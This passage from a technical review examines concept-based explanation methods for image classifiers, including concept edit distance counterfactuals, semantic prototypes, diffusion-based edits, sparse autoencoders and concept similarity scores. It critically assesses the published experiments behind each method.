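Wachter and colleagues also suggested that adversarial images don't count as "possible worlds" because they are not realistic pictures. Browne and Swift point out that people have printed such images and photographed them with poor cameras, and networks still misclassified the photographs. This shows that the images are possible, but not that realism is irrelevant. A generative model, which learns to produce pictures like those in its training data, can keep the search for counterfactuals among realistic images. *Unifying Image Counterfactuals and Feature Attributions with Latent-Space Adversarial Attacks* (Goldwasser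 and Hooker, 2025) uses a search that resembles an adversarial attack but changes the image's position on a low-dimensional surface learned by such a model. Freiesleben mentions two earlier methods that produced seemingly meaningful counterfactuals for images without higher-level concepts.

The conclusion is therefore too strong if it means that a method needs a list of concepts in advance. Someone who sees a photo of a zebra next to a version without stripes can come up with the word "stripes" themselves. They can also choose the wrong word, especially if the search has changed the lighting or the grass as well. Naming the change in advance makes this mistake less likely.

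A reason given in meaningful terms can still be a bad one. In one of Freiesleben's examples, an applicant gets a loan by claiming to have two more pets than she does. The change is described in plain English, but it tricks the bank. Browne and Swift would still count it as an explanation. They accept that a counterfactual can identify race or gender as the deciding factor, which gives people grounds to reject the decision. If a classifier decides for a bad reason, an explanation should state that reason.

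### Pricing edits by steps in a hierarchy

*Conceptual Edits as Counterfactual Explanations* (Filandrianos, Thomas and colleagues, 2022) describes each image as a set of concepts and measures how much one set must be edited to turn it into another. *Choose your Data Wisely* (Dervakos, Thomas and colleagues, 2023) extends this method to relations between objects. It takes its descriptions from a knowledge graph, a network of statements such as "this image depicts a cat" and "the cat is eating a fish".

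A hierarchy of concepts determines the size of each edit. Suppose that cats and dogs are mammals, ants are insects, and both mammals and insects are animals. The top concept, written ⊤, covers everything. The size of a replacement is the number of steps on the shortest path between the two concepts. The size of an addition or deletion is the number of steps between the concept and ⊤.

| Edit | Path | Cost |
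|---|---|---|
| Replace cat with mammal | cat, mammal | 1 |
| Replace cat with dog | cat, mammal, dog | 2 |
| Replace cat with ant | cat, mammal, animal, insect, ant | 4 |
| Add or delete animal | animal, ⊤ | 1 |
| Add or delete cat | cat, mammal, animal, ⊤ | 3 |

Most images contain several things, so the program also has to decide which concept in one image corresponds to which in the other. It tries to pair them at the lowest total cost. For two sets of concepts A and B, the concept edit distance is

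$$D(A,B) = \min_{M}\Bigl(\sum_{(a,b)\in M} d(a,b) + \sum_{a \text{ unpaired}} d(a,\top) + \sum_{b \text{ unpaired}} d(\top,b)\Bigr)$$

where M is a way of pairing concepts and d is the number of steps. To turn "cat, ant" into "dog", we can replace the cat with the dog for 2 and delete the ant for 3, a total of 5. Replacing the ant with the dog and deleting the cat would cost 4 + 3 = 7, so the distance is 5.

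Relations make the calculation much harder, because finding the smallest change that turns one graph into another takes too long for large collections. Dervakos and colleagues therefore rewrite each relation as a property of the object it starts from, so that a cat eating a fish becomes an object with the properties "cat" and "eating a fish". The program matches properties between objects, then objects between images. This loses some information but makes the search practical.

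To explain why an image didn't get a certain label, the program searches the images that the classifier did give that label and returns the one whose description has the lowest edit distance from the original image's description. The edits between the two descriptions are the explanation. The method needs only the classifier's outputs. Users can also change how much each type of edit adds to the distance. If the images show people, for example, a user can give the edit from "old" to "young" an infinite weight, because people can't become younger.

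For photographs, Dervakos and colleagues measured the distance between concepts by counting steps in WordNet's hierarchy. This has the same drawback as in Brust and Denzler's comparison of classes, because a step between two neighbouring concepts always counts as 1, regardless of how different the concepts look or how much the difference affects the classifier. Dervakos and colleagues acknowledge that counting steps may not be the best way to measure similarity of meaning.

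### From a forest to a bedroom

Dervakos and colleagues illustrate the method with a classifier that sorts pictures into "wild animal" and "domestic animal". It labels a picture of an animal in a forest "wild animal" and a picture of an animal in a bedroom "domestic animal".

To work out the costs, suppose that forests and rooms are both places, and that bedrooms and living rooms are rooms. Suppose also that a sofa is a piece of furniture, and that places, animals and furniture all sit directly below the top. We can add a third picture, of a cat and a sofa in a living room, which the classifier also labels "domestic animal". If we leave out the relations, the distances from "animal, forest" are:

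| Image labelled "domestic animal" | Cheapest edits | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Animal, bedroom | forest to bedroom (3) | 3 |
| Cat, living room, sofa | animal to cat (2), forest to living room (3), add sofa (2) | 7 |

The program returns the picture of the bedroom. The trees and the bedroom furniture might differ at almost every pixel, but the descriptions differ only in the place. A user would take the result to mean that the classifier would have output "domestic animal" if the animal had been in a bedroom.

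Dervakos and colleagues admit that they can't know whether this is true, because they have not put a bedroom behind the original animal and run the classifier again. They suggest using the result to decide what to test next. For example, if the classifier seems to rely on the room, the user can collect pictures of wild animals in bedrooms and see whether it mislabels them.

### Adding a cat to a bedroom

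One counterfactual may depend on the peculiarities of two images, so Filandrianos and colleagues also combine the counterfactuals for a whole group. A concept's importance is the number of times the edits add it minus the number of times they remove it, divided by the number of images. In their example, the target class is "veterinarian's office", and one of the three images already has that label. The edits to the second image add a human and replace an insect with a cat, and the edits to the third replace a human with a cat and remove a sofa. "Cat" therefore has an importance of 2/3, "sofa" and "insect" have −1/3 each, and "human" has 0 because it is added once and removed once.

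Filandrianos and colleagues first tested this on a classifier with a known bias. CLEVR-Hans3 contains computer-generated pictures of cubes, spheres and cylinders, divided into three classes. Every picture in one class contains a large cube and a large cylinder, and in the training pictures the large cube is always grey. A network trained on these pictures correctly classified 99% of pictures with the same bias. On test pictures with cubes of random colours, its F1 score for that class, which combines missed cases and false alarms on a scale from 0 to 1, was only 0.27. When they computed the edits that led from another class to this one, the most important additions were "grey", "grey large cube" and "grey large". For a class without a planted bias, the main additions were the blue, yellow and spherical features that define it.

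This is good evidence that the method can find a bias, because the researchers knew the right answer beforehand. But the descriptions covered every object's shape, size, material and colour, while descriptions of photographs leave out far more.

For photographs, the Athens group used pictures from COCO, a collection in which people have labelled the objects, and a classifier trained to recognise types of places. For one picture of a bedroom, the smallest change needed to reach the label "veterinarian's office" was to add a cat. The picture the program returned was also of a bedroom, this time with a cat, and the classifier had mislabelled it as a veterinarian's office. Adding a child led from "bedroom" to "playhouse", and the returned picture was again really a bedroom.

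The combined edits from "bedroom" to "veterinarian's office" mostly added animals and removed furniture, electronics and kitchens. Beds were not among the main removals, and Filandrianos and colleagues inferred that the classifier associates beds with veterinarians' offices. But they had chosen the pictures because they contained a bed or a dining table, so many of those classified as veterinarians' offices would have had beds whether or not the classifier makes that association.

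The edits towards "computer room" often added people but never computers, which looked like a programming error. When the researchers checked, most of the pictures that the classifier had labelled "computer room" contained no computers and showed people working in rooms that looked like laboratories. The explanation had helped them find a mistake by the classifier that they didn't know about.

A biased collection of pictures can make an unbiased classifier look biased. To check for this, Dervakos and colleagues repeated the analysis of "bedroom" and "veterinarian's office" on Visual Genome, another collection of photographs with labelled objects. The important edits were very similar, which they took as confirmation that the bias was in the classifier. This check helps guard against errors in one set of labels, but less against peculiarities of the photographs, because Visual Genome's photographs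 come from the pool collected for COCO.

Dervakos and colleagues then asked 33 people to judge the images that their method returned for photos of birds. Each person saw a bird along with two counterfactual images of other species, one chosen by the new method and one by a 2022 method from Simon Vandenhende and colleagues, which needs access to the network's internal layers. They had to say which bird was closer in meaning to the original, ignoring posture and background. The researchers did this for two classifiers:

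| Answer | ResNet-50 | VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|
| Image chosen by comparing descriptions | 34.93% | 23.65% |
| Image chosen by Vandenhende and colleagues' method | 14.65% | 13.68% |
| Can't tell | 50.42% | 62.67% |

Among the answers that expressed a preference, about 70% favoured the new method for ResNet-50 and 63% for VGG-16. Many answers were undecided, partly because the two methods often returned similar or identical images. The question also favoured the new method, which selects birds by comparing attributes that people had annotated, because the judges were asked about this kind of resemblance. Their answers support the claim that the returned images are close in meaning, but they can't confirm that the difference in the descriptions changed the classifier's output.

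### Rules that cover one class only

Descriptions can also show what a whole class has in common. People often explain a class by showing a prototype, a typical example. But a viewer can't tell from a picture of five coloured solids which of them matter. Even a box drawn around a small metal cube doesn't show whether its size, material, shape or position is important. *Semantic Prototypes* (Menis-Mastromichalakis, Filandrianos and colleagues, 2024) therefore adds a written rule to each prototype.

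Each image's description lists the objects in it and their attributes. The program starts with one image's description and merges it with that of the most similar image in the same class, keeping only what the two have in common. If the result also fits an image from another class, it is too general, so the program discards that merge and tries the next image. It repeats this process starting from every image in the class, then selects a few of the resulting rules that together cover as many of the images as possible.

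Take two pictures from CLEVR-Hans3's second class:

- Picture 1 contains a small purple metal cube and a small red rubber sphere.
- Picture 2 contains a small green metal cube and a small blue metal sphere.

The program compares every object in the first picture with every object in the second. The two cubes share "small, metal, cube", and the two spheres share "small, sphere". The cube in the first picture and the sphere in the second share only "small, metal", and the sphere in the first and the cube in the second share only "small". The last two results add nothing to the others, so the program removes them. The merged description is a small metal cube and a small sphere, which is the definition of the class.

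Of the images that fit the rule, the program then shows the one with the fewest additional attributes. An image with only the cube and the sphere is a better prototype than one with three more objects, even if most images in the class are crowded. Methods that choose an image near the centre of the class tend to pick one with the clutter common in that class.

The published rules match the definitions of all three CLEVR-Hans3 classes. However, the program derives the rules from the dataset's labels, so they show what distinguishes the classes in the data, which is not necessarily what a classifier trained on that data uses. To describe a classifier's behaviour, an analyst would have to replace the labels with the classifier's outputs. It is also unclear why the published rule for the first class mentions only a large cube and a large cylinder. The large cube is always grey in that class's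 training pictures, so merging them should have kept "grey".

Menis-Mastromichalakis and colleagues tested whether the prototypes help people learn. They recruited 20 doctoral candidates in computer science who knew nothing about birds. For each of six methods, the participants studied material on two similar species, called "Class A" and "Class B", and then sorted ten new photos. They saw four example images per species in every condition except the one with rules alone. The species pairs varied between methods so that participants could not reuse what they had learned.

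| What participants saw | Accuracy | Spread (standard deviation) | Preferred by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic prototypes, with rules | 83.12% | 5.19 | 50% |
| Prototypes chosen by Protodash, images only | 81.37% | 6.49 | 20% |
| ProtoPNet prototypes with a box and added explanations | 80.03% | 6.83 | 5% |
| Random images | 77.72% | 8.93 | 10% |
| ProtoPNet prototypes with a box | 77.41% | 9.98 | 15% |
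| Rules alone | 69.0% | 11.77 | 0% |

Semantic prototypes scored highest, but only 5.4 points above random images and by even less over Protodash. With about 200 answers per method, chance could plausibly produce a gap of 5.4 points. The spreads are also hard to interpret. If someone gets 83% right in the long run, their score would vary by about 12 points between tests of ten photos through luck alone. The reported spread of 5.19 is therefore probably for averages over several tests, which makes it a poor measure of how much individuals differed.

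The 14-point difference between rules alone and rules with images is much harder to attribute to chance. Some of it may come from practice, because participants saw the rules on their own before any images. Another plausible reason, based on the interviews, is that people who had not seen the birds interpreted rules such as "the bird has a plain pattern on its head" in very different ways. A written concept can connect images only for someone who knows what it looks like in them. Participants also said that the rules took more attention than plain images, and they asked for shorter rules.

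### Differences that nobody described

A method that works only with descriptions and outputs can't detect a cause that the descriptions leave out. Suppose a classifier outputs "veterinarian's office" whenever a room has a tiled floor, but the descriptions don't mention floors. If all the tiled rooms also contain cats, the method will suggest adding a cat to every bedroom, although no cat affected the output. Combining hundreds of counterfactuals doesn't help, because the cats and the tiles always appear together. The edits are the smallest changes that turn one description into another, and the classifier may have responded to something else.

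Dervakos and colleagues respond that this moves the source of error from the algorithm to the data. When a heat map highlights a dog's whole body, a user may not notice that the explanation is wrong. If the explanation is that a dog needs a red coat to count as a labrador, the user can check whether the collection contains too many red labradors. The researchers consider bad data easier to manage than a misleading algorithm, and recommend that experts, such as doctors for X-rays, choose and describe the images.

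The reply is convincing for errors that are visible in the descriptions. In an experiment with recordings of coughs, for example, the edits often changed the speaker's sex to turn a negative COVID-19 prediction positive. The researchers then checked the classifier's training data and found that 42% of the women but only 27% of the men had tested positive. But someone has to suspect a problem before they know what to check in the data, and a user who reads "add a cat" has no reason to examine the floors. Experts also describe what they consider important, whereas a classifier may rely on a scanner's marks or the shade of the background. To find out whether a classifier relies on the cat or the floor, someone has to change one and keep the other the same.

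### Editing the picture and asking again

Some earlier methods did change the classifier's input. Vandenhende and colleagues, whose method was the competing one in the bird study, took two images with different labels and replaced parts of one image's feature map with parts of the other's until the output changed. A second network restricted the swaps to parts with similar meanings, so that a beak could replace a beak but not a wing. The swaps were made in the network's internal features, so they didn't produce an edited photograph that a person could inspect. The method also didn't name the attribute that differed between the two beaks.

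Image generators can now make an edit described in words to the picture itself. In *V-CECE*, Spanos, Lymperaiou and colleagues (2025) use a hierarchy of concepts to choose the smallest edits, as Dervakos and colleagues do, then apply them one at a time with a generator. One program finds and outlines the object, and another redraws only that area and a small margin around it. After each edit, they run the classifier again and stop if the label has changed.

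Spanos and colleagues argue that earlier methods assumed that a classifier uses the same concepts as people. They also criticise methods that let a generator make any change that alters the label. If such a generator adds a blob that looks like a bus, viewers will conclude that the bus mattered, but the classifier may have reacted to the change in pixels.

Testing the edits shows that most of them aren't needed to change the classifier's label. On pictures from Visual Genome and a ResNet-18 classifier, the method of Dervakos and colleagues lists an average of 12.15 edits per image, but applying them one by one changed the label after about 2.5. For bedrooms classified by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a general-purpose model from 2024, testing the edits reduced the number of concepts with any importance from 121 to 12.

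The researchers also compared classifiers with people on photos taken from cars, which the classifiers had to label "stop" or "move". Volunteers saw the original and the sequence of edited pictures, marked the point where they thought the label should change, and judged whether the final picture looked free of faults. The averages for some of the classifiers were:

| Classifier | Edits until the classifier changed its label | Edits until people expected a change | Final pictures that looked right |
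|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet | 5.22 | 2.21 | 59.7% |
| EfficientNet | 5.96 | 2.66 | 30.2% |
| Swin | 6.31 | 2.25 | 56.7% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 2.91 | 1.88 | 69.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2.19 | 1.33 | 81.2% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with reasoning | 4.33 | 2.69 | 70.0% |

In one example, a car blocks the road and the first edit removes it. People thought the label should then be "move", and Claude 3.5 Sonnet changed its answer after that edit. DenseNet changed its answer only after six edits, by which time the generator had also removed a pavement and a building. Spanos and colleagues conclude that conventional image classifiers don't use concepts as people do, and that explaining DenseNet in human terms is pointless.

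The experiment supports a weaker conclusion. The conventional classifiers needed more edits before their labels changed, but each edit can leave visible faults, so the damage may have caused the late changes. EfficientNet changed its label for 88% to 98% of the pictures, depending on the order of the edits, but fewer than a third of the final pictures looked right. Redrawing irrelevant objects in the same way would show how often damage alone changes the label.

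The comparison also favoured the Claude models. Their instructions were to pay attention to the meaning of each class, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet itself advised the generator on where to place objects and what to draw behind removed ones. The two groups also differ less clearly than the conclusion suggests. The most important concept had an importance of 0.37 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet but 0.23 for Claude 3 Haiku, the same as for DenseNet.

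The smallest edit may also differ from the one people would think of. According to psychological research by Ruth Byrne, summarised by Freiesleben, people tend to imagine adding something rather than removing it, and to change events that were exceptional, recent or under someone's control. The concept edit distance counts adding an object the same as removing it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's most common edits from "stop" to "move" were all removals of cars, poles, streetlights or people. Few drivers would give a pole as their reason for stopping, although removing one is a small edit.

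The newest of these methods builds the concepts into the generator. In *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models*, Oueslati, Kirilenko and colleagues (2026) describe C-VCE, which uses a diffusion model to generate a picture from noise in many small steps. They inserted a concept bottleneck into the model, so at each step it predicts attributes such as "smiling" and uses them to draw the next version. To produce a counterfactual, they add some noise to a photo of a face, overwrite one of the predicted attributes, and let the model remove the noise.

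A mask keeps the change local. The model computes which parts of the picture affect the chosen concept most, and lets only those parts follow the new concept. It pulls the rest back towards the original:

$$\hat\epsilon = M \odot \epsilon_{\text{concept}} + (1-M) \odot \epsilon_{\text{original}}$$

Here ε̂ is the noise to remove at this step, M is 1 where the picture may change and 0 elsewhere, and ⊙ means multiplying position by position. The first noise estimate moves the picture towards the new concept, and the second moves it towards the original photo.

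Oueslati and colleagues compared C-VCE with an earlier method, L-DVCE, on celebrity faces. When they turned on "smiling", a separate classifier detected the smile in 97.9% of C-VCE's pictures and 99.8% of L-DVCE's. C-VCE changed the pixels less, with an average difference of 0.0156 compared with 0.0227, and avoided the glowing teeth that L-DVCE sometimes produced. Because they checked for the same attribute they had turned on, the test shows that C-VCE can add a smile, but not that it can identify which concept a classifier relies on for some other label.

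A more serious limitation appeared when the researchers tried to add beards to pictures of women, a combination that is rare in the training data. L-DVCE changed the classifier's output for 74.8% of the pictures, often by pasting on unconvincing facial hair. C-VCE did so for only 1.3%, because it mostly left the faces as they were. Oueslati and colleagues present this as consistency with the data, and it does keep the pictures realistic. But someone who wants to know whether a classifier uses beards to recognise men needs a picture in which only the beard has changed. C-VCE also removes make-up when the user turns on "male", so if the classifier's output then changes, the user can't tell which of the two changes caused it.

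## Groups of images found in a model and named afterwards

In discovery methods, a program first finds recurring patterns in a network's embeddings, without using labels. A person then looks at the images in which a pattern is strongest and names it. These methods can therefore connect two photos by their tiled floors even if nobody thought of describing floors in advance, which written descriptions can't do. The program still needs a way to decide which images belong together, and it usually goes by how close their embeddings are.

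### From clusters to sparse dictionaries

Ghorbani and colleagues (2019) introduced an early method of this kind, Automatic Concept-based Explanations (ACE), in *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations*. ACE cuts the images of one class into segments, runs each segment through a trained classifier and clusters the resulting embeddings. It discards segments that don't fit their cluster, then uses TCAV scores to rank the clusters by their effect on the class. For photos of police vans, Ghorbani and colleagues expect asphalt to form a cluster because it appears in almost every photo, while grass from a single photo should be discarded. *ConceptExplainer* (2022) is an interactive tool that includes ACE. By default, it samples 50 images per class, cuts each one three times, into 15, 50 and 80 segments, and sorts the resulting 7,250 segments into ten clusters.

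ACE groups segments by how similar they are to the network, instead of having a person sort them by eye. Ghorbani and colleagues acknowledge that the results depend above all on how reliable this measure of similarity is. If the network places drawn stripes far from photographed ones, ACE will put the two in separate clusters, or discard the drawings if there are only a few.

Clustering also assigns each segment to a single group, even if the segment shows two things, such as a zebra's legs and grass. *Concept Embedding Analysis* (2022), a review of the field, lists matrix factorisation as the main alternative. CRAFT, which Thomas Fel and colleagues published in 2023, crops the images of a class into patches and writes each patch's embedding as a weighted sum of directions, with no negative weights. If a direction mixes several things, CRAFT can repeat the factorisation on that direction's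 patches at an earlier layer.

All these methods fit the same equation, shown first for a whole collection and then for one image:

$$A \approx UV^\top, \qquad a_k \approx \sum_{i=1}^{c} u_{ki}\,v_i$$

Each row of A is the embedding of one image or segment. Each column of V is a direction that stands for one concept, and V is called the dictionary. Each row of U is an image's concept vector, which lists how strongly each of the c concepts is present in that image. The program chooses U and V to make the squared difference between A and UVᵀ small. In clustering, each row of U contains a single 1 and zeros elsewhere. In CRAFT, U and V contain no negative numbers.

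For example, a zebra photo might have the embedding (1.4, 4.8, 0) and a striped sofa the embedding (−1.8, 2.4, 4). A reader can't easily tell from these numbers what the images share. If the dictionary consists of (0.8, 0.6, 0), (−0.6, 0.8, 0) and (0, 0, 1), which turn out to stand for animals, stripes and upholstery, the zebra is 4 times "animal" plus 3 times "stripes", so its row of U is (4, 3, 0). The sofa is 3 times "stripes" plus 4 times "upholstery", so its row is (0, 3, 4). The 3 in the middle of both rows shows that the images share stripes.

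A sparse autoencoder (SAE) usually has a dictionary with many more directions than the embedding has numbers, but uses only a few of them for each image. A small network computes the concept vector u from the embedding a, and the SAE then rebuilds the embedding:

$$u = \mathrm{ReLU}\bigl(W(a-b)\bigr), \qquad \hat a = Vu + b$$

ReLU replaces negative values with zero, and training sets W, V and b. In the simplest version, training minimises

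$$\lVert a-\hat a\rVert^2 + \lambda\sum_i |u_i|$$

where the second term pushes most of the strengths to zero and λ controls how hard it pushes. Other versions simply keep the K largest strengths.

A short list of concepts is easier to read but leaves more out. Pach, Karthik and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, trained SAEs on CLIP's embeddings of ImageNet photos. The rebuilt embeddings recovered 31% of the variation in the originals when one concept was active per image, and 75% when 50 were.

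### Naming a unit from its strongest images

Researchers call a direction, together with its strength in each image, a unit or neuron. To name a unit, a person looks at the images in a collection where the unit is strongest. Pach and colleagues named units "pencil", "polka dots" and "shipwreck" this way.

A unit's top images often fit several names. If they all show a koala close up, the unit might stand for koalas, grey fur or animal faces that fill the frame. Checking how strongly the unit activates for distant koalas and for other grey animals would help to decide between these names. Looking at more of the top images probably wouldn't help.

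Changing a unit's strength provides another check. Pach and colleagues tried this with LLaVA, a model that answers questions about images and gets its visual input from CLIP. They gave LLaVA a blank white picture and asked for a short love poem. Raising the "pencil" unit gradually turned the poem into one about pencils. They then raised 1,000 units one at a time and asked for a one-word description of the blank picture. The words tended to fit the raised unit's top images better, with the average CLIP similarity between them rising from 0.212 to 0.259. For comparison, an ImageNet photo has a similarity of 0.283 to its own class name and 0.185 to a random one.

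### One unit for photos, drawings and words

A unit called "zebra" should respond to the line drawing as well as to photos. In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, Goh and colleagues (2021) found units that respond this broadly in CLIP itself, without using an SAE. Unit 244 in CLIP's next-to-last layer responds to photos of spiders and of Spider-Man in costume, to comics and drawings of Spider-Man, and to an image of the word "spider". They contrast it with a unit from Inception, an earlier image classifier, that responds to photos of faces but not significantly to drawings of them. OpenAI's post about the discovery, *Multimodal neurons*, compares the Spider-Man unit to a human neuron that responds to photos and sketches of the actor Halle Berry and to her written name.

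A network can connect images that have almost nothing in common visually. CLIP plausibly does this because it was trained on images matched with captions. Schwettmann and colleagues (2023), in *Multimodal Neurons in Pretrained Text-Only Transformers*, reported multimodal units in language models that had learned from text alone before researchers connected them to an image network. Training on matched images and captions may therefore not be necessary for such units to form.

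These units don't always group images by meaning in the strict sense. A tarantula and a comic-book hero share a name and an emblem but are not the same kind of thing. A few striking examples don't show how common such units are, either.

### Comparing garments by discovered concepts

We can compare an SAE's concept vectors in the same way as lists written by hand. In *But Are These Images Conceptually Similar?*, Roberts, Velioglu and colleagues (2026) do this for clothes. Their measure, Conceptual Similarity (CSIM), is the cosine similarity of two images' concept vectors. The zebra photo and the striped sofa, with concept vectors (4, 3, 0) and (0, 3, 4), have a CSIM of 9/25, or 0.36. The researchers learned a dictionary of 1,000 concepts from garment photos, using embeddings from DINOv3, a successor to DINO and DINOv2.

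They then altered garment photos and compared each copy with its original. The table shows some of the results alongside two older measures. A lower LPIPS number means the two images are more similar.

| Change to the photo | LPIPS distance | SSIM | CSIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small rotation | 0.129 | 0.823 | 0.946 |
| Shift | 0.448 | 0.663 | 0.953 |
| Greyscale | 0.066 | 0.999 | 0.997 |
| Inverted colours | 0.574 | 0.118 | 0.956 |
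| Heavy blur | 0.374 | 0.830 | 0.819 |
| Blank white image | 0.457 | 0.731 | 0.069 |
| Random noise | 1.32 | 0.043 | 0.051 |

SSIM scores a blank white image as closer to the garment photo than a shifted copy of that photo, because white background fills most of the picture. LPIPS gives the two nearly the same distance from the original. CSIM scores the shifted copy as clearly closer, which is what a shopper would want.

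The test favours CSIM somewhat, because Roberts and colleagues chose the dictionary size to do well on this task. CSIM falls close to zero for blank images and noise, but it stays above 0.8 after heavy blur or heavy compression. These results only partly support their claim that CSIM correctly falls close to zero after severe changes.

Roberts and colleagues count greyscale and inversion as changes that should lower the score, and attribute the high values to DINOv3's embeddings. This is plausible, since the original DINO was trained to ignore changes of colour. Whether 0.956 is a mistake depends on which concepts matter. Inverting a picture of a white T-shirt with navy stripes produces a black one with pale yellow stripes. The pattern, neckline and sleeves stay the same, so the score should be high for someone searching for a style of shirt but low for someone who needs a white one. In other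 pictures, most of the meaning can depend on colour. A red traffic light turns cyan when inverted, so it no longer means stop. The results for greyscale and inversion suggest that CSIM gives little weight to colour, which is a serious gap in a measure for clothes.

Users can correct some gaps of this kind by multiplying each concept's strength by a weight before the comparison. To demonstrate this, Roberts and colleagues used a smaller dictionary of 100 concepts, kept the 59 that they judged relevant, and applied them to a second collection of garments. The table shows the average similarity for several kinds of pair:

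| Garments compared | No weights | Distinguishing concepts removed | Only those concepts kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Striped and plain | 0.55 | 0.72 | 0.40 |
| Floral and striped | 0.54 | 0.71 | 0.40 |
| Long and short sleeves | 0.50 | 0.59 | 0.09 |
| V-neck and round neck | 0.63 | 0.64 | 0.43 |

Removing the neckline concepts barely changed the result, probably because patterns and other features dominate the similarity between those garments. The weights work as the arithmetic implies, but the researchers selected the garments by the strength of the same concepts they then removed, so an increase was likely from the start. They have not yet studied whether the weighted scores match what users want.

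### Which concept makes a pair or a group similar

CSIM replaces the original embeddings with concept vectors, so it doesn't explain why two embeddings are close in the first place. Roberts, Bevandić and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining Image Similarity with Automatically Extracted Concept Activation Vectors*, tackle this by removing one concept at a time and measuring how much the similarity changes. If f is the similarity measure, the importance of concept k for images i and j is

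$$e_k(i,j) = \bigl[f(a_i,a_j)-f(a_i-u_{ik}v_k,\;a_j)\bigr] + \bigl[f(a_i,a_j)-f(a_i,\;a_j-u_{jk}v_k)\bigr]$$

The first bracket removes the concept from image i, and the second removes it from image j. The zebra and the striped sofa have a cosine similarity of 0.36. Removing "stripes" from either embedding reduces it to 0, so the importance of "stripes" is 0.36 + 0.36 = 0.72. Removing "animal" from the zebra raises the similarity to 0.6, and the sofa has no "animal" to remove, so the importance of "animal" is −0.24. A concept's importance is therefore positive when both images have it and negative when only one does.

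To explain a group G, the method averages over all its pairs:

$$e_k(G) = \frac{2}{|G|(|G|-1)}\sum_{i<j} e_k(i,j)$$

Averaging a concept's importance over pairs can make it seem to explain why a group is similar even when some members lack it. In Goodman's example of three two-coloured discs, any two discs share a colour but no colour appears on all three. If each colour has a strength of 1, the importance of blue is 1 for the pair that shares it and about −0.21 for each of the other two pairs, an average of 0.20. Red and yellow have the same average, so all three colours would seem to explain the group's similarity. Counting how many members contain each concept would show that each colour appears on only two of the discs.

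Roberts and colleagues tested the removal step on collages of four CIFAR-10 pictures, treating each of the ten classes as one concept. For 3,000 pairs of collages, they removed a shared concept from one collage and checked whether the similarity fell. Cosine similarity fell in 91% to 95% of cases. The average fall was 6.7% for collages with the same four pictures and 20.9% for those with only one picture in common, so most of the similarity remained even after the method removed the only shared picture. Every collage has the same layout, and different classes can share features. In one example, removing "truck" from a collage made it less similar to another with a car but no truck, presumably because both vehicles have wheels and windows.

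The collages don't test whether a concept can connect images that look different, because the researchers deliberately limited the variety within each class. They used one picture per class according to the main text, but ten according to the appendix.

In a second test, the researchers checked whether the importances contain enough information to recover the similarity score. They fitted a linear regression on 80% of 3,000 random pairs to predict each pair's score from its 1,500 importances, then tested it on the rest. An R² of 1 means perfect prediction, and 0 means no better than always guessing the average. The method's importances gave an R² of 0.94 for cosine similarity and 0.87 for Euclidean distance. Multiplying the two images' concept strengths, as in CSIM, gave 0.88 and 0.85.

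A high R² is evidence that the importances track the similarity score, but not that the concepts mean anything to people. Each importance is a difference between similarity scores, so the importances already largely contain the score. For the dot product, which is the sum of the products of matching entries, the paper proves that the importances add up to twice the similarity if the dictionary rebuilds the embeddings exactly. For the zebra and the sofa, the dot product is 9, the importance of "stripes" is 18 and the other two importances are 0. The proof holds for any exact dictionary, even if nobody could give its directions sensible names.

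The regression also fails for larger dictionaries. With 2,000 concepts, R² fell to −14.8 for cosine similarity and −230 for Euclidean distance, far worse than always predicting the average. This is likely because the regression had to estimate about 2,000 coefficients from only 2,400 pairs.

The evidence on real garments consists of examples. For a striped shirt and a striped blouse, the most important concept was unit 1184, whose four strongest patches all show stripes. Another of the top five concepts seemed to respond to the contrast between a garment and its background, which few shoppers would consider a reason to call two shirts similar. Roberts and colleagues also plotted the embeddings of the 250 images in which the "stripes" unit was strongest. Short-sleeved shirts gathered on one side of the plot and long-sleeved shirts on the other, so images that share one concept can still be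 separated by another.

### A score that favours uniform groups

An SAE can have thousands of units, too many for people to inspect. Researchers have therefore tried to measure automatically whether a unit stands for a single concept, a property they call monosemanticity. Pach and colleagues run a collection of images through a separate network and compute the cosine similarity s of every pair. A unit's score is the average of these similarities, weighted by how strongly the unit responds to both images:

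$$\mathrm{MS}_k = \frac{\sum_{n\neq m}\tilde a_{nk}\,\tilde a_{mk}\,s_{nm}}{\sum_{n\neq m}\tilde a_{nk}\,\tilde a_{mk}}$$

Here ã is the unit's strength in an image, rescaled from 0 to 1. The paper's printed formula divides by the number of pairs instead, but its description and reported values, which reach 1.00, fit a weighted average.

The score relies on the assumption that images of the same concept have similar embeddings, which is circular if the purpose is to find out whether a concept connects images that look different. Suppose two photos of zebras have a similarity of 0.8, two drawings of zebras also have 0.8, and a photo and a drawing have 0.2. A unit that responds equally to two photos and two drawings scores 0.4, while a unit that responds only to four photos of zebras in grass scores 0.8, even though the first unit is a better match for the word "zebra".

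The published examples fit this prediction. Of two units with scores of about 0.9, one responds to close-ups of koalas and the other to hockey, and the images in each set look very much alike. At lower scores, the top images show less similar or completely different objects and scenes. Pach and colleagues take this as a sign that the unit has several meanings, but a unit for stripes could also respond to completely different objects, such as a zebra, a shirt and a fence. The score can't distinguish such a unit from a random mixture of images with the same similarities.

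Pach and colleagues ran a more informative experiment with photos of plants and animals. They trained an SAE with five nested levels, whose sizes matched the numbers of kingdoms, phyla, classes, orders and families in the collection. The average score rose from 0.06 at the first level to 0.24 at the last. A unit for "plant" would have a low score because its top images would range from moss to oak trees, even though "plant" is one concept. Some of the low scores may still come from units that mix several concepts, because the levels matched the biological hierarchy only loosely.

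People broadly agreed with the score. In 1,000 questions, 71 participants saw the top 16 images of two units and chose the set that "looks more similar and focused on the same thing". The majority chose the higher-scoring unit 79% of the time, and more than 90% of the time when the scores differed by over 0.5. But the question combines appearance and meaning. A participant shown one set of near-identical koalas and another of varied striped objects could reasonably choose the koalas, even if each set had a single theme.

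The gap in scores between SAE units and CLIP's original units is also partly due to how the score is calculated. The best SAE units score between 0.57 and 1.00 and the average SAE unit scores 0.03 to 0.23, while the original units all score about 0.01. An original unit is active to some degree on nearly every image, so nearly every pair of images counts towards its score. The score is therefore close to the average similarity of the whole collection, whatever the unit's top images show. An SAE unit is zero for most images, so its score depends only on the few where it is active.

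### How the score depends on the embedding

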